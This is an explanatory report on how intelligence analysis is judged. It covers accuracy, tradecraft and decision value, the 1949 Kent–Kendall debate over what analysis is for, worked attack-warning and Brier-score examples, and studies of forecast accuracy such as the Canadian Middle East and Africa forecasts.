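# Competing standards for judging intelligence analysis: accuracy, tradecraft and decision value

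## What intelligence analysis is and three ways to judge it

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign states, armed groups and other threats, much of it secret, into judgments that officials can use. Since the 1940s, practitioners and scholars have argued about what makes it good. Some assess it by whether the judgments proved accurate, others by tradecraft (the methods analysts use to reach and express those judgments), and others by whether it helped the person who had to decide. An analysis can do well by one standard and badly by another, and the events that might show how good it was often come late, are ambiguous or never happen.

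### From raw information to finished analysis

Most of the public evidence on judging analysis comes from the United States, which has 18 intelligence organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes how they divide the work. The National Reconnaissance Office runs satellites, the National Security Agency intercepts signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works on imagery and maps. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency both collect and analyze intelligence, and the latter concentrates on foreign militaries.

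Collectors bring in raw information, such as an intercepted call, a photograph of a rail yard or an informant's story. An analyst compares these items, decides how far to trust each one, fills gaps with assumptions and inferences, and then writes or briefs a judgment, which is called finished analysis.

Analysts can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Gregory Treverton, who once ran the process that produces the most formal US assessments, gives an example in *What Should We Expect of Intelligence?* (2011). In the 1970s, émigrés arrived in the West with stories of Soviet toasters that were liable to catch fire, and the demographer Murray Feshbach brought back figures showing that male life expectancy was falling. Washington assumed that Soviet defense industry was very different from ordinary industry, and blamed drinking for the deaths. Emmanuel Todd used the demographic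 figures to predict that the Soviet Union would collapse, but because he wrote in French, he had little effect on Washington.

The people who receive finished analysis are called its customers. In the United States they include the president, the National Security Council, government departments, military commanders, Congress and law enforcement. What they receive varies widely. A pilot may get the location of an enemy unit, while the president gets a daily brief. According to Treverton, much of that brief consists of items from recent collection plus commentary. The public also receives a little analysis. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the law requires, covers serious threats to the country, mainly over the following year.

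The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, which gives the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that the National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior experts, produces it after consulting all the agencies. NIEs concern the future, though the people who write them resist the word "prediction". One participant, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, calls them "considered judgments as to the likely course of events". When officials need a narrower question answered at short notice, the council can produce a Special NIE.

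The council sits inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Until 2004 the Director of Central Intelligence led the CIA, managed the other agencies and advised the president. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a national commission recommended splitting the job, and Congress did so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) lists the new director's duties as overseeing the agencies, managing the national intelligence budget, setting priorities for collection and analysis, and establishing policies that ensure sound analytic methods "independent of political considerations". ODNI therefore both writes the standards for analysis and issues some of the analysis.

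*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and has only recently resumed work on some of them. In July 2026 the office's acting director announced a 30% staff cut, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The current director, Jay Clayton, is trying to bring some of those people back, according to NBC News reporting cited in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026).

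### Why outcomes are a poor guide

For much intelligence work, the natural test of a judgment, which is to see whether it comes true, either can't be run or gives an unreliable result.

One difficulty is that analysts face different kinds of questions. In *Risks and Riddles* (2007), an essay for Smithsonian magazine, Treverton separates puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as how many warheads a Soviet missile carried, has an answer, even if the other side is hiding it. A mystery has no answer yet because it depends on the interaction of many factors, including choices people have still to make. The date of the Soviet collapse was a mystery. Treverton thinks the country might have lasted decades longer without Mikhail Gorbachev.

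Puzzles aren't necessarily easier. Finding Osama bin Laden took a decade, and participants in the decision to raid his compound in 2011 put the odds that he was inside at no better than six in ten. But the raid itself would establish whether he was there.

Some mysteries are eventually resolved. In June, everyone can see whether a war has started, but that single outcome is weak evidence of how likely war was in January. Similarly, the Soviet collapse does not prove that an analyst who had given it one chance in ten was wrong. Other mysteries, especially those about motives, may never be resolved. Whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction was a puzzle, and American intelligence got it wrong. Treverton suggests that analysts might have done better to ask whether Saddam could fear his neighbors more than the United States, and so boast of weapons he didn't have. That question was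 a mystery, and searching Iraq could do little to answer it, though a search could establish whether he had the weapons.

Time also makes accuracy hard to judge. Mark Lowenthal and Ronald Marks, both former CIA officials, point out in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* (2015) that very little analysis consists of point predictions, and that years may pass before anyone knows whether a given piece was correct. Some forecasts have no date at which to check them. In March 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee considered when the Soviet Union might feel ready to risk a major war. It thought war unlikely before 1952 but set no end date for the forecast, and Kevin Riehle observes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) that the text could have applied to the rest of the Cold War.

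Even a forecast with a date may be hard to judge. Stephen Marrin (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Intelligence Analysis*, imagines an analyst who calls a coup likely within six months, when it actually happens after twelve. Strictly, the analyst was wrong, but a customer who had prepared for a coup would hardly complain. The word "likely" also allowed for the possibility that no coup would happen.

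Secrecy makes this worse because a foreign government that hid its plans before an event still has good reason to hide them afterwards. An agency may therefore be unable to learn whether it judged that government's intentions correctly. Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst, notes that this feedback can be as hard to collect as the original information.

The most awkward case is a warning that prevents what it warns of, which Marrin calls a self-negating prophecy. An agency forecasts an attack, the government prepares, the enemy sees the preparations and calls off the attack, and the forecast looks wrong. General Martin Herem described the problem to his new intelligence chief, Margo Grosberg, when he became commander of Estonia's defense forces in December 2018. "Failure is written into your job description," he said, according to Roonemaa and Epner's *How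 Estonia's Military Intelligence Secretly Helped Ukraine* (2023).

Herem considered a case in which intelligence raises the alarm and the country mobilizes, pulling thousands of people out of their jobs for months, but no attack comes. Nobody will ever know whether the enemy never meant to attack or was scared off. The commander will then find it close to impossible to ask the government for a second mobilization. In Herem's view, that is a failure, and so is hearing the alarm and not asking for mobilization. Treverton describes the same problem in counterterrorism, where a year without a major attack might reflect good prevention, good luck, or a threat that was never as large as people thought.

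### Accuracy, tradecraft and decision value

*Accuracy* is how closely an analyst's judgments match what happened or, for a puzzle, what was the case. Marrin insists that judgments be assessed as the analyst stated them, including any doubts. A reviewer who removes every "probably" to make scoring easier is assessing a claim the analyst would not have accepted.

*Tradecraft* covers the methods of sourcing, reasoning and expressing uncertainty that analysts are expected to follow. A reader can judge it on the day of publication, since it concerns how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the United States, the standard is a directive called ICD 203. Analysts can use good methods and still reach a wrong conclusion. Before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Grosberg's service concluded that the Russian forces on the border were too few for the job. By his account, they were about a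 third of what the operation required, but Russia attacked anyway. Competent graders might well disagree about whether the analysts reasoned soundly and Russia acted foolishly, or whether the analysts failed to examine an assumption that Moscow would count troops as they did.

*Decision value* is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out with the analysis than without it. It depends on what the customer could do and what was at stake. Because it is based on what people could know at the time of the decision, later luck doesn't change it.

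Decision value is easily confused with two other ideas. The first is *customer satisfaction*, which is how useful customers say an analysis was. Lowenthal and Marks define utility, their second standard, the same way, as whether policymakers found the analysis useful. Marrin warns that this measure is unreliable because officials may dislike analysis that conflicts with their preferences or suggests that a policy is failing. An official can also be pleased with a report that confirms what he was going to do anyway, even though it has no value for that decision.

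*Influence* is whether the analysis changed what the customer did. The change may be for the worse, as when a customer sends troops to the wrong border because of a confident but mistaken report. Influence is also hard to trace. Riehle once delivered a product to a customer and a few days later saw an operation directly in line with what he had written. He never found out whether the two were connected.

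Marrin and Riehle divide the subject a little differently. Marrin considers accuracy, the prevention of surprise, and whether decision-makers found the work relevant, influential or useful. He finds fault with all three standards. Perfect accuracy is impossible, and adversaries work hard to cause surprise. He agrees with the political scientist Richard Betts that some failure is inevitable and that agencies should aim for small improvements, much as a baseball player tries to raise a batting average. More fundamentally, he argues that people apply different standards because they have never agreed on what analysis is for, a dispute as old as the modern agencies.

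Riehle starts instead with how agencies have judged analysis in practice. They have graded its tradecraft, checked its accuracy, and asked whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He concludes that none of these methods is foolproof and that judging analysis is about as hard as producing it, but that each can help identify work that comes near the ideal and that others can learn from. In this report's terms, the third method is a test of influence. Decision value is closer to one of Marrin's senses of "useful", which is achieving policy outcomes.

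Riehle's best example of why the distinction matters is an October 1990 NIE, *Yugoslavia Transformed*, which forecast that the Yugoslav federal system would be gone within a year and that severe violence between its peoples would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June, and wars followed. Riehle thinks the estimate would also have scored well on most of today's tradecraft standards. Yet it had little effect on American policy. Officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of the most senior, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and didn't accept the estimate's conclusions.

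The estimate therefore failed on influence, but its decision value is less clear. According to the estimate, the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. If that was right, and holding the country together was the only aim under consideration, even an attentive White House would have gained nothing by reading it. But if officials had other decisions to make, such as how to prepare for refugees or whether to plan for peacekeeping, the estimate could have been very useful, and those who ignored it lost that benefit.

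### The attack-warning case

An invented example makes it easier to keep the standards apart. A government asks its intelligence agency whether a neighboring state will attack within 90 days. In comparable situations an attack follows 10% of the time. The agency can't say yes or no, but it can sort the situations. In a fifth of them it reports a 40% chance of attack, and in the rest 2.5%. Its reports are well calibrated, meaning that attacks follow about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Over 1,000 such situations the record would look like this:

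| Agency's report | Situations | Attack follows | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The government can reinforce the border at a cost of 20. If an attack comes, the reinforcements prevent a loss of 100. We assume that the reinforcements limit the damage without changing the chance of an attack, so that Herem's problem doesn't affect the calculation.

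This time the agency reports 40%. Ninety days pass and no attack comes. Was the report good?

Anyone judging its accuracy has to start from the outcome. The quiet border counts a little against the agency, since a rival that had said 5% would look better this time. But 120 of every 200 such warnings end the same way. To find out whether 40% was sensible, the judge needs many of the agency's other warnings and their outcomes, and a real agency will seldom have 200 comparable cases.

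A grader judges tradecraft from the report itself and the file behind it, without using the outcome or anything in the table. The grader checks which sources the analysts relied on, whether they disclosed the weak ones, and whether they considered that the troops might be on exercise. If the 40% came from one informant whom nobody had checked, and the analysts concealed this, the tradecraft was bad, and it would have been just as bad if the troops had invaded the next morning.

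Decision value also depends on the cost of reinforcing (20), the loss from an attack if the government sits still (100), and what the government would have done without the report. Knowing only that attacks follow 10% of the time, the government should sit still, because the expected loss of 10 is less than the cost of reinforcing. At 40% the expected loss is 40, and it should reinforce, so the report changed the right choice. The government then spent 20 with no visible benefit, which may leave the defense minister dissatisfied, but the money was well spent given what anyone could have known at the time. If reinforcing had cost 50, the same report, just as accurate and well made, would have given the government no reason to reinforce.

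## The Kent–Kendall debate: what analysis is for

The dispute about purpose that Marrin blames for the rival standards goes back at least to 1949, when Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in wartime intelligence, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. CIA analysts came to treat the book as a founding text of their profession. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist also at Yale, reviewed it in *World Politics* and rejected much of Kent's account of the job. The fullest account of the exchange is Jack Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (1992). Davis, a CIA analyst who served under Kent in the 1960s, worked from the two texts, Kent's papers and interviews with people who had known them.

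### Kent's doctrine of distance

Kent's doctrine owed much to what happened to his own office. During the war he worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. In August 1942 the branch learned that the Allies planned to invade North Africa, and Kent and his staff produced a report on Morocco in a single 50-hour session (Scoblic 2018, *Beacon and Warning*). When the war ended, the branch moved to the State Department, which split its researchers among the regional bureaus to work directly for policy officials. Kent resigned in 1946 and began the book soon after.

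Kent wanted analysts to produce three forms of knowledge about other countries: basic description, such as terrain, population and ports; current reporting; and "speculative-evaluative" knowledge, his term for judgments about what other states were likely to do. He thought that, given enough description and reporting, analysts should be able to make "shrewd guesses" about how any country would behave in any circumstance.

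*The Content of Intelligence*, an unsigned paper in CIA files that appears to be Kent's own condensed version of the book, illustrates the detail he had in mind. The officer in charge of unloading American equipment at Algiers had excellent information about the port, but nobody had told him that wine barrels and bales of straw covered the docks, or how wide the streets were. He had to move fighter aircraft to a nearby airfield and took the wings off because he wasn't sure the planes would fit through the streets, though at least one route turned out to be wide enough.

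Kent thought analysts should serve policymakers without joining them. They should stand behind the people in charge "with the book open at the right page" and point out facts those people were neglecting. If asked, they could analyze alternative courses of action, but "without indicating choice". In the attack-warning case, Kent's analysts would report the 40% chance and, on request, compare reinforcing the border with doing nothing, but they would leave the decision to the government.

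Kent wanted to keep analysts in a separate organization, partly because he expected policy officials who controlled their own analysts to use them as extra staff or bury them in trivial questions. He believed that good administration could fix some of that, but he saw no way to stop those analysts from bending their conclusions toward what their bosses hoped or feared. He thought a bureau's habitual "slant" or "line" could distort their work just as official US policy could.

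But Kent considered too much distance the greater danger. Analysts who didn't know what a policymaker was trying to do couldn't help him, and Kent called intelligence that people ignored "useless". As a compromise, he wanted analysts to have their own organization but use every available device to stay in touch with their customers. In a 1948 letter to the CIA's director, which Kerbel and Olcott quote in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers* (2010), he proposed that an analyst sit in on staff discussions at the National Security Council. Analysts would then learn exactly what the council needed, and the council might change its request once it knew what they could do.

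### Kendall's objections

Kendall had run the CIA's Latin American branch for about a year. In *The Function of Intelligence*, Kendall (1949) credited Kent with describing intelligence in enough detail for a serious public debate about its place in a democracy to begin. His best-known criticism was that Kent and the intelligence leaders of the day had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". After violence broke out in Colombia in 1948, the agencies were embarrassed that they hadn't told Secretary of State George Marshall the day and hour it would start. Kendall thought this was the wrong thing to be embarrassed about, because it meant treating history as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that analysts were supposed to read out to the planners.

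Kendall distinguished absolute from contingent predictions. An absolute prediction might say that General de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. A contingent prediction would identify the factors that will determine whether and when he comes to power, and explain how outsiders could influence them. An absolute prediction therefore gives a single probability for an event, while a contingent prediction gives a probability for each action the government might take.

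The difference can matter a lot to the person deciding. In the version of the attack-warning case where reinforcing costs 50, more than the expected loss of 40 from sitting still, the original warning alone leaves the government with no action worth taking. Now suppose the analysts add that the neighbor is afraid of a blockade, and make the contingent prediction that a private assurance on this point, at a cost of 5, would cut the chance of attack to 25%. Giving the assurance lowers the expected total to 30, which is 5 for the assurance and 25 for the remaining risk, so it is better than sitting still.

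Kendall also objected that Kent had excluded American policy from what analysts studied. They had to stop their research at the three-mile limit, the edge of US waters, even when the question they were researching extended into the United States. As a result, Kendall said, intelligence reports never considered any American policy except the one in effect, because the alternatives counted as "domestic matters".

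Kendall also thought Kent's analysts would serve the wrong people, becoming research assistants to policy planners such as George Kennan at the State Department. He wanted them to inform "politically responsible laymen", meaning elected leaders, whose picture of the world shaped the major decisions. Davis reads the phrase as including the leaders of Congress, a view well outside the mainstream in 1949.

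Kendall's remaining complaints were about the research itself. He argued that Kent's approach came from wartime, and that its focus on enemies and possible enemies drew attention away from the larger question of what role the United States wanted in the world. He also called the approach "crassly empirical". He wanted fewer people processing documents and more people trained in social science theory, with time to think and a telephone line to the field.

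Some of this criticism was fair. *The Content of Intelligence* explicitly leaves out knowledge of the domestic scene, and Kent gave a chapter of the book to prediction. But the charge that he neglected what the United States could change is too strong. *The Content of Intelligence* also advises policy leaders to find out before they act how another country will receive the policy, how it could resist, and where its "specific vulnerabilities" lie. In one example, an official asks Congress for relief money, some of it for China. Kent wanted him to know whether the famine there was chronic, because food shipments might then be a poor way to pursue American aims. Scoblic also describes Kent's speculative form of intelligence as covering what the United States could do to alter another state's course.

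### Whether there was a debate

Davis found too little evidence to conclude that Kent and Kendall ever had a debate, at least in the sense of a contest between two camps. He suspects that Kendall spoke for hardly anyone but himself. Most of the argument in Washington at the time was about what kind of central agency to build and how it should relate to the departments' own intelligence offices. The two men did talk, and Kent's preface thanked Kendall and three others for reading the manuscript. Kent never answered Kendall's review in print, though he kept a torn-out copy and mocked one of its phrases in a note.

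Later writers have sharpened the contrast. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, presents the two as the defining voices of a national debate, which Kent won with a model that strictly separated intelligence from policy. Brown quotes Kent's demand that analysts know policymakers' minds, but treats it as a paradox. It looks less paradoxical alongside the 1948 letter, in which Kent said how it might work. Brown also describes contingent prediction as prediction for cases where many variables interact. This leaves out Kendall's main point, that outsiders could influence some of those variables.

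Kent and Kendall agreed that analysts needed guidance from policymakers and weren't getting it on the biggest decisions. Kent would keep asking for it, whereas Kendall, as Davis reads him, thought policymakers wouldn't give any until analysts offered them more than Kent allowed. Kendall therefore wanted analysts to raise possible uses of American influence without being asked. The two also disagreed about elected leaders, but neither disagreement was a choice between isolating analysts from policymakers and having them engage.

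### From a purpose to a standard

Neither Kent nor Kendall set out a theory of how to grade analysis, but their positions suggest that the standards compete because people disagree about what analysis is for. Kent saw its purpose as describing the world, including where it is heading, so his standard would be accuracy, or sound tradecraft where nobody can check accuracy. Kendall wanted analysis to help leaders shape events, which would make decision value the test.

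A standard of quality does seem to presuppose a purpose, but the purpose doesn't settle which standard to use. A hospital exists to make people well, but its staff check thermometers against a known temperature rather than by counting recoveries, because a true reading is all a thermometer can contribute. Someone who accepts Kendall's view of what analysis is for could still grade analysts on accuracy, because analysts control their own judgments but have little control over what a president does with them.

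The step from description to accuracy has a different problem, which is that there are far too many true things to describe. Everything the officer at Algiers read about the port may have been correct, but he lacked the width of the streets, which mattered only because he had aircraft to move. Ard (2026), reviewing Peter Grace's *The Intelligence Intellectuals*, mentions a similar criticism by the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. that choosing facts already takes a value judgment. Kent would probably have agreed, since he wrote that analysts weren't paid to pursue knowledge for its own sake. So even on his view, accuracy is only part of the test, and a grader also has to ask whether the analysts answered a question that mattered.

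Accuracy was also hard to use as a standard. Abbott Smith, who succeeded Kent as head of the office that wrote the National Intelligence Estimates, concluded that a complete statistical audit of the estimates was impossible. According to Scoblic, Smith added that even a successful audit would not fairly measure how good they had been. The remaining standard was method, in which Kent had always put great faith.

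The step from shaping events to decision value is sounder, but decision value doesn't replace accuracy. Suppose attacks follow only 10% of the warnings in which the agency puts the chance of attack at 40%. A government that reinforces at a cost of 20 would then spend 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10, so it would do better to ignore the warnings. Other errors do no harm. If the agency says 35% when it should have said 40%, the government still reinforces. Decision value shows which errors matter, but someone still has to check whether the analysts made them.

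The kind of analysis Kendall preferred is much harder to score than an absolute prediction about a public event. Once the government has given its neighbor the private assurance, a quiet border proves as little as it would after Herem's mobilization. Checking the claim that an assurance cuts the risk from 40% to 25% would take many similar crises, some with the assurance and some without. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because governments might have given the assurance mainly in the milder crises.

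Decision value also depends on whose aims are used to measure it. The figures of 20 and 100 in the attack-warning case are the government's valuations, and an opposition party might choose very different ones. Kendall thought elected leaders should set the aims. But Davis offers a reason to keep some of the distance Kent wanted between analysts and policymakers: officials with rival policies, and Congress, may trust an independent office more than one that belongs to a single policy team. A report can't improve a decision if the person deciding doesn't believe it, so independence may matter even to someone who cares only about decision value.

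### Where Kent moved

Kent joined the CIA in 1950 and ran its estimates office from 1952 to 1967. At first his doctrine suited the way Washington worked. President Eisenhower held regular, planned meetings of the National Security Council, and officials included the estimates in the briefing books. Under President Kennedy's looser style, the analysts were often a day late. Ray Cline, who headed CIA analysis in the 1960s, compared Eisenhower's system to football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, and Kennedy's to basketball, where the players never stop moving.

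Cline and others wanted to respond by getting closer to policymakers. Kent opposed this, telling a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would begin to "serve power rather than truth". Davis found that Kent, in his draft memoirs, seemed proud of never having bothered to learn where the main policymakers stood on the questions his office was assessing. This was quite a change from his earlier writing, which said that analysts couldn't serve without knowing the policymaker's mind.

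In a mid-1960s talk that became the essay *Estimates and Influence*, Kent imagined that intelligence officers had three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to have a good influence on policy. He advised them to keep the wishes in that order. Analysts who chased influence would come to seem like one more policy lobby, and an unwelcome one, while those who concentrated on knowledge and credibility might find that influence followed. By then he also knew that customers' reactions proved little. According to Scoblic, officials who agreed with an estimate felt they had learned nothing, and officials who disagreed attacked its methods or its authors.

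After he retired, Kent moved partway back toward favoring closer contact between analysts and policymakers. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) quotes his notes for lectures he gave to analysts in the early 1970s. Kent now said that a warning is complete only when the recipient "hears, believes, and acts", even if acting means only calling colleagues together to discuss the threat. He thought this seldom went well. Analysts warn too often because they dread missing something important. Officials know this, and they also know that even a minor crisis in a small country can take up the time of 100 people. Of his remedies, he stressed "more talk between the two".

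He still worried about closeness between analysts and officials. The same notes describe cases, including his office's 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba, in which both groups shared a conclusion and neither tested it hard enough. But treating a warning as incomplete until someone acts on it is very different from the three wishes. This standard judges analysts partly by their influence, but it doesn't test decision value, because a government that mobilizes over a careless false alarm has also heard, believed and acted on a warning.

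### Opportunity analysis

Kendall's idea later reached the CIA under another name, though Davis found no sign that the people who brought it there had read Kendall. Robert Gates, who took over the agency's analytic directorate in 1982, had worked on the National Security Council staff and concluded that CIA analysts understood every government except their own. He wanted each assessment to explain its implications for American policy and, ideally, to identify an opportunity or a threat. Many analysts resisted. Davis was teaching a course for analysts at the time, and his students regularly cited Kent against Gates, even though Kent had also told analysts in 1949 to get to know the policymaker's world.

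By the 1990s people were calling this work opportunity analysis. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, lists what it should identify: openings to advance American interests, the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements, factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of particular American actions. The last two items are close to Kendall's contingent prediction. Doug MacEachin, who led the directorate from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to study the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan the game, rather than to predict the score. The scout then watches from a booth for weaknesses the coach can exploit.

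In 1992 Davis judged that analysts still didn't broadly apply Kendall's approach, but ten years later he said the directorate regularly called opportunity analysis central to its work. Several outside reviews in 1996 had urged a similar shift, and two of them considered irrelevance a bigger danger than politicization, the bending of analysis to suit a policy. Davis wasn't a neutral observer, since he had testified before one of the two panels and belonged to a third group, which concluded that analysis should help policymakers shape the future rather than predict it.

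Some customers want analysts to go further than Kent would have allowed. Thomas Fingar, then an analyst at the State Department, once briefed Secretary of State Madeleine Albright on new information about a Middle Eastern country, and she asked him what she should do about it. He replied he didn't do policy. She said she didn't do analysis, and asked again. Fingar said he didn't know enough about her objectives. She told him she wanted to know what he thought, whether or not she followed his advice, and he suggested a course of action.

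Kerbel and Olcott tell this story as evidence that senior officials welcome this kind of conversation. It probably is, but an official may welcome advice that doesn't improve her decisions. The agencies have had little evidence of whether the advice officials welcomed was also useful. Kerbel and Olcott found that agencies measured how much analysis they produced rather than how useful it was, and that most analytic offices either didn't collect figures on who used their work and for what, or guarded them closely.

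## Accuracy: counting how often analysts were right

Kent wrote that "How good is your batting average?" was one of the questions estimators were asked most often, and that none was harder to answer. A baseball player's average is the share of his turns at bat that end in a hit, and Riehle points out that three in ten is very good. Nobody knows what average would be very good for an analyst, or even what counts as a hit. If an analyst gives an attack a 40% chance and no attack comes, the forecast isn't exactly wrong, so measuring accuracy requires a score that works on probabilities.

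### The Brier score

Researchers commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over N forecasts the average is

average Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the probability in forecast i and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

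Analysts can't expect to improve this score by exaggerating. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of attack is 40%. Her expected score is 0.24 if she reports 40%, but it worsens to 0.40 if she reports zero to look decisive.

In the attack-warning case the agency said 40% and no attack came, so it scores 0.40², or 0.16. A rival who ignores all the intelligence and says 10% every time scores 0.01. On this one outcome the rival looks far better. Over the full 1,000 situations the order reverses:

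| Agency's report | Outcome | Situations | Agency's score | Score for always saying 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Attack | 80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 40% | No attack | 120 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2.5% | Attack | 20 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 2.5% | No attack | 780 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 1,000 | 0.0675 | 0.09 |

The agency's average is 25% lower than the rival's. Yet the rival is as well calibrated as the agency, since attacks follow 10% of the rival's 10% forecasts. The rival lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

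The average Brier score splits into these two qualities plus a term for the questions themselves:

average Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is the overall frequency of the event times the frequency of its not happening, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It is also the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency. Discrimination compares groups of forecasts that share a stated probability. It is the squared gap between each group's attack rate and the overall rate, averaged over all the forecasts, which gives 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² = 0.0225. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its attack rate, averaged the same way. It is zero for this agency, so the score is 0.09 − 0.0225 + 0 = 0.0675.

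Poor calibration can offset the benefit of good discrimination. If the agency had sorted the situations the same way but said 70% in place of every 40%, its calibration error would be 0.018 and its average score 0.0855, and it would lose four-fifths of its advantage over the rival.

### How many outcomes it takes

The agency beats the rival by an average of 0.0225 per situation, but the margin varies widely. After a 40% warning, the agency wins by 0.45 if an attack follows and loses by 0.15 if none does. The margin's standard deviation is about 0.137, six times its average.

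One quiet quarter is almost no evidence of whether the agency is any good. With n independent cases, the standard error of the average margin is 0.137 divided by the square root of n. It takes about 150 cases for the expected gain to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Even then, an agency this good would fall short of the threshold about half the time. At one forecast every 90 days, a single border would take 37 years to supply 150 cases, and successive quarters on the same border are hardly independent.

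In practice, a scorekeeper has to pool forecasts about many countries and subjects to get a large enough sample, but those forecasts may be too different to score together.

### Early batting averages

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 assessments of Communist intentions that it had written since January 1947. As Riehle recounts, it classed 25 as correct, 8 as "not yet proved incorrect" and 3 as wrong. All three errors concerned China. The British had little intercepted material there and, the reviewers admitted, didn't yet understand how the new leaders thought.

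If we leave out the eight open cases, the committee was right 89% of the time. But it completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Neither miss lowered the score, because the review covered only written forecasts. Counting them as errors doesn't really solve this, since there is no natural limit to the list of things nobody forecast. The reviewers noticed these omissions, and also that they had worded some judgments so equivocally that they left themselves a wide margin of error.

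Korea had surprised the Americans too. From 1955 Kent's office ran "validity studies", which reviewed National Intelligence Estimates, usually after six to twelve months, and sorted their main judgments into on target, off the mark and cannot tell. The studies never produced a clear overall accuracy rate. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Kent's successor Abbot Smith explained why he had given up on calculating one.

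Smith reckoned that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. He guessed that the great majority were correct, but this didn't impress him because most had been too easy. A high average would mean about as much as a major league team's average against amateurs. Scoring only the important judgments would help, but someone would have to choose them, and which ones matter isn't always obvious at the time. In 1958 an NIE might have mentioned in a subordinate clause that relations between China and the Soviet Union were unlikely to change. Smith thought hardly anyone would have questioned the clause then, though in hindsight it would rank among the worst errors.

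Many of the judgments were impossible to check, such as forecasts of how other countries would respond to actions that Washington never took. Smith also didn't know how to score the word "probably", which in Kent's usage meant about 60 or 65%. If the event didn't happen, he wasn't sure whether to count the estimate as 60% wrong.

Under the Brier score, the forecast in that last question gets 0.36, and nobody draws a conclusion until many more forecasts have been scored. The score is less useful for Smith's hardest case, the September 1962 estimate on Cuba. The estimate never stated that the Soviets would "probably" not put offensive missiles on the island, but it left readers with that impression. Smith thought the analysts had wanted to convey that the deployment was unlikely, yet so dangerous that the government should prepare for it. If they had written that and put the chance at 20%,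 they would have scored 0.64, which is very poor, even though the advice might have been good.

Smith did make one tally himself, after Senator Thomas Dodd attacked the agencies' record in 1969. He reviewed the most important Soviet weapons systems and concluded that NIEs had forecast every one before it appeared, though the dates they gave were usually too early. An October 1954 NIE, for example, forecast the first Soviet intercontinental missile for about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and it entered service in 1960. That is a respectable record, but Smith started mostly from weapons the Soviets had built, so a forecast of one they never built could hardly count against him. He admitted that a critic could draw up an opposing list and that neither list would settle anything.

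### The Canadian forecasts

An agency can avoid some of Smith's difficulties by attaching numbers to its forecasts when it makes them and tracking all of them, not just the ones somebody remembers. One office in the Canadian government did this. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. In their internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

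Customers never saw the numbers. Mandel wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that analysts used them as a reminder of what their own words were supposed to mean. Alan Barnes was already tracking how the forecast events turned out when he met Mandel. For the study, two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

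The average Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for someone who always stated the overall frequency of events. The discrimination term was 0.182, so the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes. The calibration error was 0.016. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, where a forecast is least informative. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

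The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They were better at separating what would happen from what wouldn't than their cautious probabilities reflected, and the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes showed that more extreme probabilities would have matched the outcomes better. Changing every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, cut the gap to 4.6 points. But they worked out these changes using known outcomes, and they warned other agencies not to copy them without first studying their own forecasts. Customers who had learned that the analysts were underconfident might also be adjusting for it already, in which case changing the forecasts would correct for it twice.

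Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts make a habit of caution because they must defend each forecast to their managers and skeptical readers.

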